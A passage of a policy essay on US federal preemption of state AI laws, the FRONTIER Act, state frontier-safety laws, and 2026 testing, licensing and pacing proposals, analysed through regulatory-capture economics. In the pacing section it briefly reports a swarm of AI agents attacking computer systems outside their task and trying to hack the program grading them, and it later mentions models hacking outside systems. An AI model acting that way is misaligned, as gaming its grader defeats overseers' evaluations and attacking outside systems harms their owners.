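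In return, the bill would create federal duties in the same three areas. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The largest of them would also need a federally licensed verifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out that the whistleblower protections were gone. Employees could report a problem to the Commerce Department, but, as the critique *Congress moves at tech pace* put it, "they just can’t keep their job afterward".

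The preemption clause has three other problems. One is that the word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case California's existing law would survive, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' account, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says the clause is aimed at laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed or were about to pass at the time. A court might have to choose between the clause's wording and that intention.

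The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to frontier developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that had trained a frontier model for $900 million would have to publish a report on the model, but it would not need a framework or an audit, and no state could require it to have them.

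The last problem is that the ban on state rules would start when the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the largest would have even longer to hire a verifier. If courts decided that the ban covered existing state laws, frontier developers could go a year without state or federal framework requirements. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, it would grow about tenfold in that year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

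### The Senate draft and the case for self-regulation

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a tougher Senate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published its text.

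Anthropic had already helped delay it. The company wanted developers to have to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to halt models, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

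Other Republicans wanted no new federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. But he said a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its "edge to China". Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

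Johnson's argument concerned a halt to all AI development, which the FRONTIER Act would not impose. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one model for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Self-regulation also works poorly in a close race, because a company that stops to fix a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage between American companies, but it would leave Chinese competitors free to continue, which is the strongest part of Johnson's case.

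Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would limit that power by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill, which critics of regulation see as heavy-handed, would therefore also protect developers from improvised federal action.

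### The November revision and the next Congress

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The summary calls for "floor preemption", meaning federal law would set a minimum. More protective state laws would stand, and the federal rules would apply where a state had weaker laws or none.

This revision would give up most of what OpenAI had asked for. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and federal duties everywhere. The revision removes the danger of a gap in regulation, provided a stronger state law stays in force while the federal rules are being developed.

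Somebody would have to decide which laws are stronger. Suppose federal law required a detailed incident report within ten days, and a state required a much shorter one within two. A company might argue in court that the state law protects people less because its report is less informative.

| Attempt | What states would lose | Duration | Offered in return | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
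| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws | 10 years, then 5 | No federal rules | Removed by the Senate |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Some federal funds, if their rules are burdensome | No end date | No federal rules | White House policy |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and any laws that courts strike down | No end date | A proposal to Congress | In force |
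| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Power to regulate AI development | 3 years | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside verification | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Permanent | Federal duties in the same areas, and emergency orders | In committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with details unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care and a power to block releases | Stalled |
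| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal minimum | Full text not released | A federal minimum in every state | Being drafted |

No federal statute preempts state AI laws yet. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee as its senior Democrat, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. A bill that bans state AI laws without setting strong federal rules now has little chance of passing. But Trump can veto a strong federal bill until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. If neither side gives way, states will continue to regulate AI themselves.

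### What the state frontier laws require

Few of the bills that alarmed OpenAI became law. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, but only two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were major laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Illinois added SB 315 in July 2026. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act named these three laws as targets. Other state laws, including AB 2013 and rules on chatbots, also bind frontier developers but deal with different problems.

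SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

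New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has similar requirements. It was the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

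None of the three laws requires a developer to get state approval before training or releasing a model. Their revenue thresholds also spare startups most of the compliance work. Relief from these laws would therefore mainly help the largest companies, although Lehane had argued that relief from state rules would help companies of all sizes.

### How much could safety rules slow the leader?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in late 2025 that safety rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act might add about 1% to the cost of training a model. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, that would cut its advantage to about 9.9 times.

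Aschenbrenner's rough rule that effective computing power grows tenfold a year turns the difference into time:

log₁₀(10 ÷ 9.9) ≈ 0.0044 years, or about 1.6 days.

The rule includes gains from better algorithms. If we count only computing power and assume it triples every year, the delay is about 3.3 days. Either delay is much shorter than the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December 2026.

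The tenfold advantage is uncertain, but the answer hardly depends on it, because a 1% loss of computing power delays a developer by the same number of days whether it has three or thirty times as much as its rival.

The 1% figure looks high for the biggest companies. A developer that just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. One percent of that is $33 million, enough to employ 66 specialists at $500,000 each. Writing a framework and filing incident reports should take far fewer people, especially since the leading developers already published frameworks before any state required them. For a developer that spends $1 billion over three years, 1% pays for only six or seven such specialists and might not also cover an audit.

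Alexander's estimate is weakest for rules that cause delay instead of raising costs. A developer cannot pay to avoid a compulsory 30-day wait, and 30 days is almost a third of a 93-day lead. To do the same damage through costs alone, rules would have to consume about 17% of a developer's effective computing power. Delaying a release does not always delay research, since the company can train its next model while it waits. But if the rule also covers internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could, research might stop too.

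The estimate also leaves out burdens that don't appear in a compliance budget. Lawyers may hold back a model because nobody knows how a court will read a new law, and senior researchers may spend weeks answering regulators' questions. If such demands took 2% of the time of everyone who matters to progress, the company would lose about a week a year. A state law that barred developers from using important training data could do more harm than all the safety rules together.

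Alexander is not neutral, since he favors safety rules and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which uncontrolled AI threatens humanity. But his arithmetic holds up well for the laws that states have actually passed, and it is consistent with experience so far. SB 53 was in force throughout the months of 2026 in which American models proved or disproved some of mathematics' most famous conjectures. That makes a large delay unlikely, though nobody could detect a delay of a few days.

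The claim that state laws slow frontier AI enough to affect the race is therefore weak today. It could become stronger if a large state passed a much stricter law, such as a licensing requirement for training runs. The risk of such a law is a better argument for preemption than the number of state bills.

### The best case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers the same version everywhere, so it cannot easily make one model for New York and another for Texas. In practice, the strictest large state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, even though voters in other states did not elect its legislators.

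The federal government also has classified information that states lack, and testers need it to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If a model escaped and attacked computers in twenty states, federal officials could coordinate the response and talk to foreign governments, and the developer would not have to deal with a separate agency in each state.

The differences between state laws are small now. A company can meet New York's 72-hour deadline and send California the same information early. But states could later pass laws that no company could obey together. One state might require a developer to publish detailed results of its biological safety tests, while another forbade publication because the details could help terrorists. Obernolte wants a national law to give developers "clear rules of the road", as he put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer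 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

This case would apply just as well to any product that companies sell unchanged across the country, so it doesn't depend on a race with China or a short timeline. It also supports preemption only if Congress writes the national rule, because fifty sets of rules are at least as good as none at preventing a catastrophe.

Short timelines are a reason to rely on whichever government can act first. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than sixteen months after the veto. Congress has been debating AI safety since at least Altman's testimony in May 2023 but has not passed a comparable law. Anyone who expects transformative AI within two or three years has reason to keep the state laws until a federal one is ready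 to replace them.

### Amodei's objection to a ten-year freeze

In a June 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, Amodei used his short timeline to argue against the ten-year moratorium, which he called "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that nobody could say what it would be like in ten. Without a federal plan, he argued, the moratorium would stop states from acting and leave no national policy in place.

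He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce serious risks, and he accepted that such a law could override state laws.

Anthropic had an interest in this proposal. It already published a safety framework, so a disclosure law would cost it little, and it later endorsed SB 53. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic no great advantage over its main rivals. (Amodei's testing proposals of 2026 would cost developers much more.)

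Supporters of the moratorium answered that Congress could end the freeze early if AI became dangerous, and that states could still enforce general laws against fraud or negligence. Some called it a "learning period", in which legislators could see how the technology developed before regulating it. Supporters often cited the precedent of the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access for three years. Congress kept renewing that ban and made it permanent in 2016, so the precedent also suggests that temporary freezes can be hard to end.

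Repealing the freeze would be hard because it would need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, perhaps during a crisis and against lobbying by companies that benefited from it. General laws would help after an accident, but they would not require a developer to publish a safety plan beforehand.

The best argument for overriding state AI laws starts from Amodei's forecast. If the next few years will decide who leads in AI, a badly written state law would do the most damage during those years. But Congress could have addressed that risk by banning only state licensing of training, leaving the hundreds of other state rules on AI in place.

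Events since then support Amodei's argument. Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety in the seventeen months since the Senate vote. If the ten-year freeze had survived, states could not have enforced SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and frontier developers would have faced only voluntary federal reviews and a voluntary accord. Supporters of the freeze could reply that Congress would have acted sooner if the states had not acted first. But under the freeze, companies would have had less reason to accept federal rules, because they would already have had the preemption they must now bargain for.

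## Mandatory testing and licensing: the same forecast used for stricter rules

Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze partly because he thought AI might transform the world within two years. In 2026 he cited a similar forecast when he asked Congress for rules much stricter than any state has passed. Altman had proposed government licenses three years earlier, when his timeline was much longer.

### Altman changes his mind twice

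On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a three-part plan to senators. An agency would license only AI above a certain level of capability. The government would write safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check that developers complied.

Six days later, Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence*, which said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields "within the next ten years". Ten years is not a short timeline, but they wanted institutions in place well before the technology arrived.

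Critics quickly accused Altman of regulatory capture. OpenAI led the market, and a license is hardest to get for companies still trying to catch up. Altman replied that week that the rules should apply only above a capability threshold and leave startups and open-source developers alone. In October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

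Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a hearing on winning the AI race. When Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States followed Europe in requiring developers to get approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still accepted some regulation, as long as it did not slow American companies down.

His timeline had shortened by then. In January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Someone who thinks the race with China is decisive could defend asking for lighter rules as AGI gets closer, but the forecast alone can't explain the change. Neither can the simplest version of the capture charge. OpenAI was still a market leader in 2025 and had more competitors, so a license that kept them out would have been worth at least as much to it as before.

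### What a developer may do while officials are silent

By 2026 companies had proposed several kinds of rule, which differ most in what happens if the government never responds.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | The developer can release the model | California's SB 53 |
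| Testing without a veto | Submit the model for outside evaluation | The developer can release it after a deadline | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
| Testing with a veto | Submit the model for outside evaluation | The developer can release it once the tests are done | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
| Licensing | Get official approval | The developer has to wait | Altman's plan, May 2023 |

A staff shortage at the agency therefore has opposite effects under licensing and under a veto. If officials can properly review four models a year and developers finish ten, six models must wait under licensing, including safe ones, whereas under a veto those six are released without a proper official review, including any dangerous ones. Short timelines make such a shortage more likely because a new agency has little time to hire.

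### The June 2026 proposals

Amodei argued for binding rules on 10 June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive if existing trends continued for only another year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. He said he had not asked for such rules earlier because in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real problems. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead, partly to gather evidence for a better law.

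He said the evidence had now arrived, and his main example was his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, whose cybersecurity abilities he considered a threat to banks, infrastructure and national security. His argument therefore depends less on the forecast than the argument for racing does. Even if transformative AI took until 2040, banks would still need protection from models that already exist. His appeal to new evidence also resembles the trigger that Anthropic proposed in 2025. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what evidence would activate that trigger, and Anthropic both proposed it and announced that the evidence had arrived.

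The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

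According to Quartz, a covered developer would have to test its models, publish summaries of the results, and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them. It would also have to protect its models from theft. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over one of the four dangers. The evaluators could be a federal agency or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects.

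Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, but the comparison makes his proposal sound stricter than it is. The FAA uses licensing, so a new airliner can't carry passengers until the agency has certified its design. Anthropic's framework would let officials stop a model but would not make every model wait for their approval. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

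OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days earlier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require developers to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wanted the federal rules to replace state ones.

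Congress could override state laws in a sentence, and Khan's main worry is that it would do so before anyone has an accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be testing. Anthropic's framework depends on the same two measurements. Until they exist, a veto on those grounds would depend heavily on officials' judgment, which would make it easier for companies to challenge in court and for a hostile administration to abuse.

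Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has reason to worry about. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist, as Quartz reported.

### From testing to pacing

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

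He answered the old objection that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He agreed that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 the models were capable enough to study, and he thought studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this view a slowdown is most useful shortly before AI becomes critically dangerous, so the policy depends on getting the timeline about right. If powerful AI were still fifteen years away, researchers would use most of the time gained now to study the wrong systems.

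The essay set out three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Nolan (2026) reported the decision the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

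In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a full pause as impossible and undesirable. According to VandeHei and Allen, he suggested that, in addition to the government power to block training or releases, developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

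The wait would end automatically, without anyone's approval. Its effect depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and makes no progress during the wait.

| Wait | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 |
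| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 |

In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model. A 90-day wait would slow research most when AI does most of the work, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. While humans still do most of it, the wait would be a small burden and have little effect on the pace of research.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version itself. Amodei said the period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

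On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo in favor of limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They proposed that the limits evolve over time and that developers be required to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold of capability. If a government enforced that requirement, it would amount to much the same thing as the advance approval Altman had called disastrous about a year and a half earlier. But he and Brockman mainly want AI companies to agree on the limits, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

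The memo refers to a measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. It is calculated as

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the model's average error in predicting each next word or fragment (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one). A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is cheap to measure and hard to fake on text the model has never seen. As a legal threshold it has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which score corresponds to the ability to escape human control, and developers add many abilities after the stage of training that perplexity measures.

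In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the memo a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is a fair criticism of the principle about evolving limits, which contains no number. It is a less fair criticism of the requirement to prove that safeguards work, which would be demanding if someone other than the developer judged the proof.

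### How a company can gain from its own regulation

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. The few firms that benefit lobby hard for it, while the millions of customers who share the cost each lose too little to organize against it. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing, where the people already in a trade help decide who else may enter it.

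Stigler's theory fits the license Altman proposed in 2023 well. Testing is harder to explain this way because the company that proposes it has to pay for tests too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, shows that a firm can profit from something that makes its own business more expensive, as long as its rivals suffer more. The rivals raise their prices or sell less, and the firm gains customers or can charge more. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the firm to lose money first.

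Bruce Yandle added a political explanation of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983. Some American states and towns banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition for the day. The Baptists were no less sincere because bootleggers profited, and politicians could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. In the AI debate, the same company can make the moral case for a rule and profit from the reduced competition.

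### A $30 million rule

If testing, auditing and security paperwork cost every covered developer $30 million a year, whatever its size, that would be 6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.1% for one with $30 billion. David Sacks's argument depends on this difference. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models.

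Salop and Scheffman's theory can be used to estimate the size of this incentive. If the large company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $60 million in additional sales to cover the $30 million. That is only 0.2% of its revenue, but 12% of the smaller rival's. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it drove that rival out of business or took a modest share of sales from a dozen like it, but not if it only slightly hindered one small competitor.

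The example works for costs that are the same for everyone, such as an annual audit, but not for fines based on worldwide revenue, which grow with the company. A mandatory wait most harms a developer with a large business that depends on having the newest model, and barely affects one that never trains at the frontier. However, a wait that applies equally to all the leading companies also makes it harder for the second-place company to overtake the leader by working faster, which gives the leader some protection.

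### Who is in and who is out

The compute threshold in Anthropic's framework, 10²⁵ operations, is also the one the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a model carries systemic risk. It is low by 2026 standards. Reaching it takes around seven million chip-hours on AI chips from 2023 or 2024, which costs about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported Sacks's complaint that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations that leading models use, and that it would burden smaller developers.

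He is right about the distance from the frontier. In the June framework, however, the financial condition mostly determines who is covered. A university, or a startup with $40 million in revenue, could spend $14 million on a training run and remain exempt. A laboratory with no customers would be covered if it trained such a model and spent more than $1 billion a year on research. This is sensible, because a model can be dangerous before anyone pays for it.

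Sacks had raised the same objection on 17 October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the bill kept June's financial condition, "most" is a large exaggeration, although the bill could cover more companies over time. A startup that earns $50 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year would pass $500 million in a little over three years. His objection is much stronger if the drafters dropped the condition.

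Improving algorithms are a good reason to keep the compute threshold low. If they keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model as capable as today's leading ones would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two years and one of 10²⁵ in about four (log₃ 100 ≈ 4.2). Anthropic expects this problem and says it may make sense to add a threshold based on what a model can do.

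The $500 million threshold also gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose a company has $499 million in annual AI revenue and a 20% profit margin. If its revenue grows to $501 million, it owes $30 million in compliance costs, and its profit won't recover until revenue reaches about $650 million. Some companies would hold back their growth or split in two. Labor rules have had a similar effect in France, where Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that firms bunch just below 50 employees, the size at which many regulations begin. Congress could reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties or by paying for a company's first few evaluations.

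Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which promised to protect startups but did not define the threshold. The audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" when a startup tries to enter the frontier tier. Exempting small firms protects them while they stay small, but the companies most likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic are those about to cross the threshold.

### Open weights and the companies that adapt them

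Many businesses download an open-weight model and adapt it to their own work instead of training one from scratch. Adapting a model often takes less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. Sacks says that fixed testing costs do "not work at all" for the many custom models made this way.

Whether he is right depends on whose training operations the law counts. Imagine a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that adapts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the law counts only the company's own training, the adapted model is exempt, even if the company has removed the safeguards. If it also counts Moonshot's, the company may have to test every version it makes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a compromise, under which a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing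 power used for the original training. That threshold exempts nearly all business users, but it also exempts modifications that need little computing power and make a model dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such modifications.

Open-weight developers face another disadvantage under a veto. If Anthropic releases a model through its own servers and officials later find it dangerous, the company can switch it off that day, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Officials would therefore need to be more certain that an open-weight model is safe before approving it, and an American developer such as Amazon would find it harder to publish one. Businesses that prefer open weights might then use Chinese models, which American officials can't inspect before release.

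This would help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, and it would also reflect a real difference in risk.

### Why don't the companies just slow down?

Sacks's other main objection is that nobody is forcing the companies to hurry. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, summarized it as "You Don’t Need Washington’s Permission to Slow Down". The same week, Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to the developers.

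One company can't delay the frontier by delaying its own models. Suppose three developers are equally advanced and one waits 90 days. The other two carry on, so the world's most capable model appears on the same day as before, with almost no gain in safety. If all three wait, that model appears 90 days later. Amodei concludes that only a law can ensure everyone complies.

Anthropic's behavior suggests how much a company will slow down on its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". So Sacks is partly right that companies can slow down without permission. But the 14-day wait Anthropic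 imposed on itself is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants for everyone, which is roughly what one would expect if competition were keeping it from waiting longer.

The companies could try to agree among themselves, but antitrust law makes this difficult. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products might count as one. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Companies can usually share safety research or write common technical standards, but Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the more useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without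 government support.

Critics see this as the most suspicious part of the plan. A line displayed with The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The danger is real because leading developers spend billions of dollars on training largely because their competitors do. An agreed slowdown would let them all spend less while still selling their existing models.

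That is a reason to prefer a public law to an exemption that lets the companies set the pace in private. If Congress sets the waiting period, outsiders can comment on it, smaller developers can lobby against it, and a later Congress can repeal it. A waiting period set by law requires no antitrust exemption by itself, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

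### Capture, concern or both

A company's motives are hard to observe, but its behavior can suggest them. If it only wanted protection, it would ask for rules that barely burdened it and for something valuable in return, such as immunity from lawsuits. If it were only worried about the danger, it would accept rules that hurt it and start following them before it had to.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. An incumbent seeking protection would want relief from stricter state rules and from liability more than anything else on offer. OpenAI's June blueprint does worse because it combined an end to state rules with a test that could not stop a release, though Khan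 notes that it rejected blanket immunity for severe harms.

Other evidence counts against Anthropic. In June it asked for a government power to block models, then it opposed the Senate draft's ongoing power to halt them. The company could reply that it wanted a narrow power with protections against political abuse, as it had described in June. An outsider can't easily distinguish that position from ordinary lobbying against an inconvenient rule.

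Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day the November proposals were announced, according to Parekh, which suggests investors did not expect the proposals to hurt the company. The rise is equally consistent with a belief that regulation will protect Anthropic and a belief that Congress will do nothing, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of either.

Employees are in some ways better witnesses than chief executives, because they gain less from taking a public position and risk more. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, reports that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition in favor of pacing. Many of them presumably hold shares that could lose value if OpenAI slowed down. Their signatures make it unlikely that the fear is only a marketing device, though they don't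 show that management shares it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Another way to test a developer's motives would be for Congress to offer to raise the compute threshold, or to pay for smaller developers' evaluations. Sacks said in October that some ideas in the bill could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies. Neither change would weaken the rules for the largest companies, so a developer worried mainly about its own and its closest rivals' models should accept them, perhaps with a clause covering small but dangerous models. A developer that wanted to burden its challengers would resist.

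Both motives can easily be present at once. People who are afraid of AI founded Anthropic and spent years building safety teams before any law required them. The rules they sincerely favor are therefore the ones their company can follow most cheaply. In Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, the two motives belonged to different groups. Here the same people can hold both, and nobody, perhaps including the executives, can say how much of the support comes from each.

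Congress can judge a proposed rule without knowing its sponsor's motives. A test that would catch a model capable of designing a pathogen is worth having even if its sponsor profits, and good intentions don't justify a needless audit. Officials can concentrate on who pays, where the thresholds are, and who writes the tests.

Who writes the tests may matter more than the $30 million. Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be a leading developer. That developer could then shape the tests around its own methods, which would cost it much less than trying to drive out rivals with paperwork.

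Private evaluators have an additional conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI at little cost. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that the government approve any private evaluators and always keep the authority to act when they fail.

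### What the calls for regulation have produced

The main national result so far is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to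 set safety standards.

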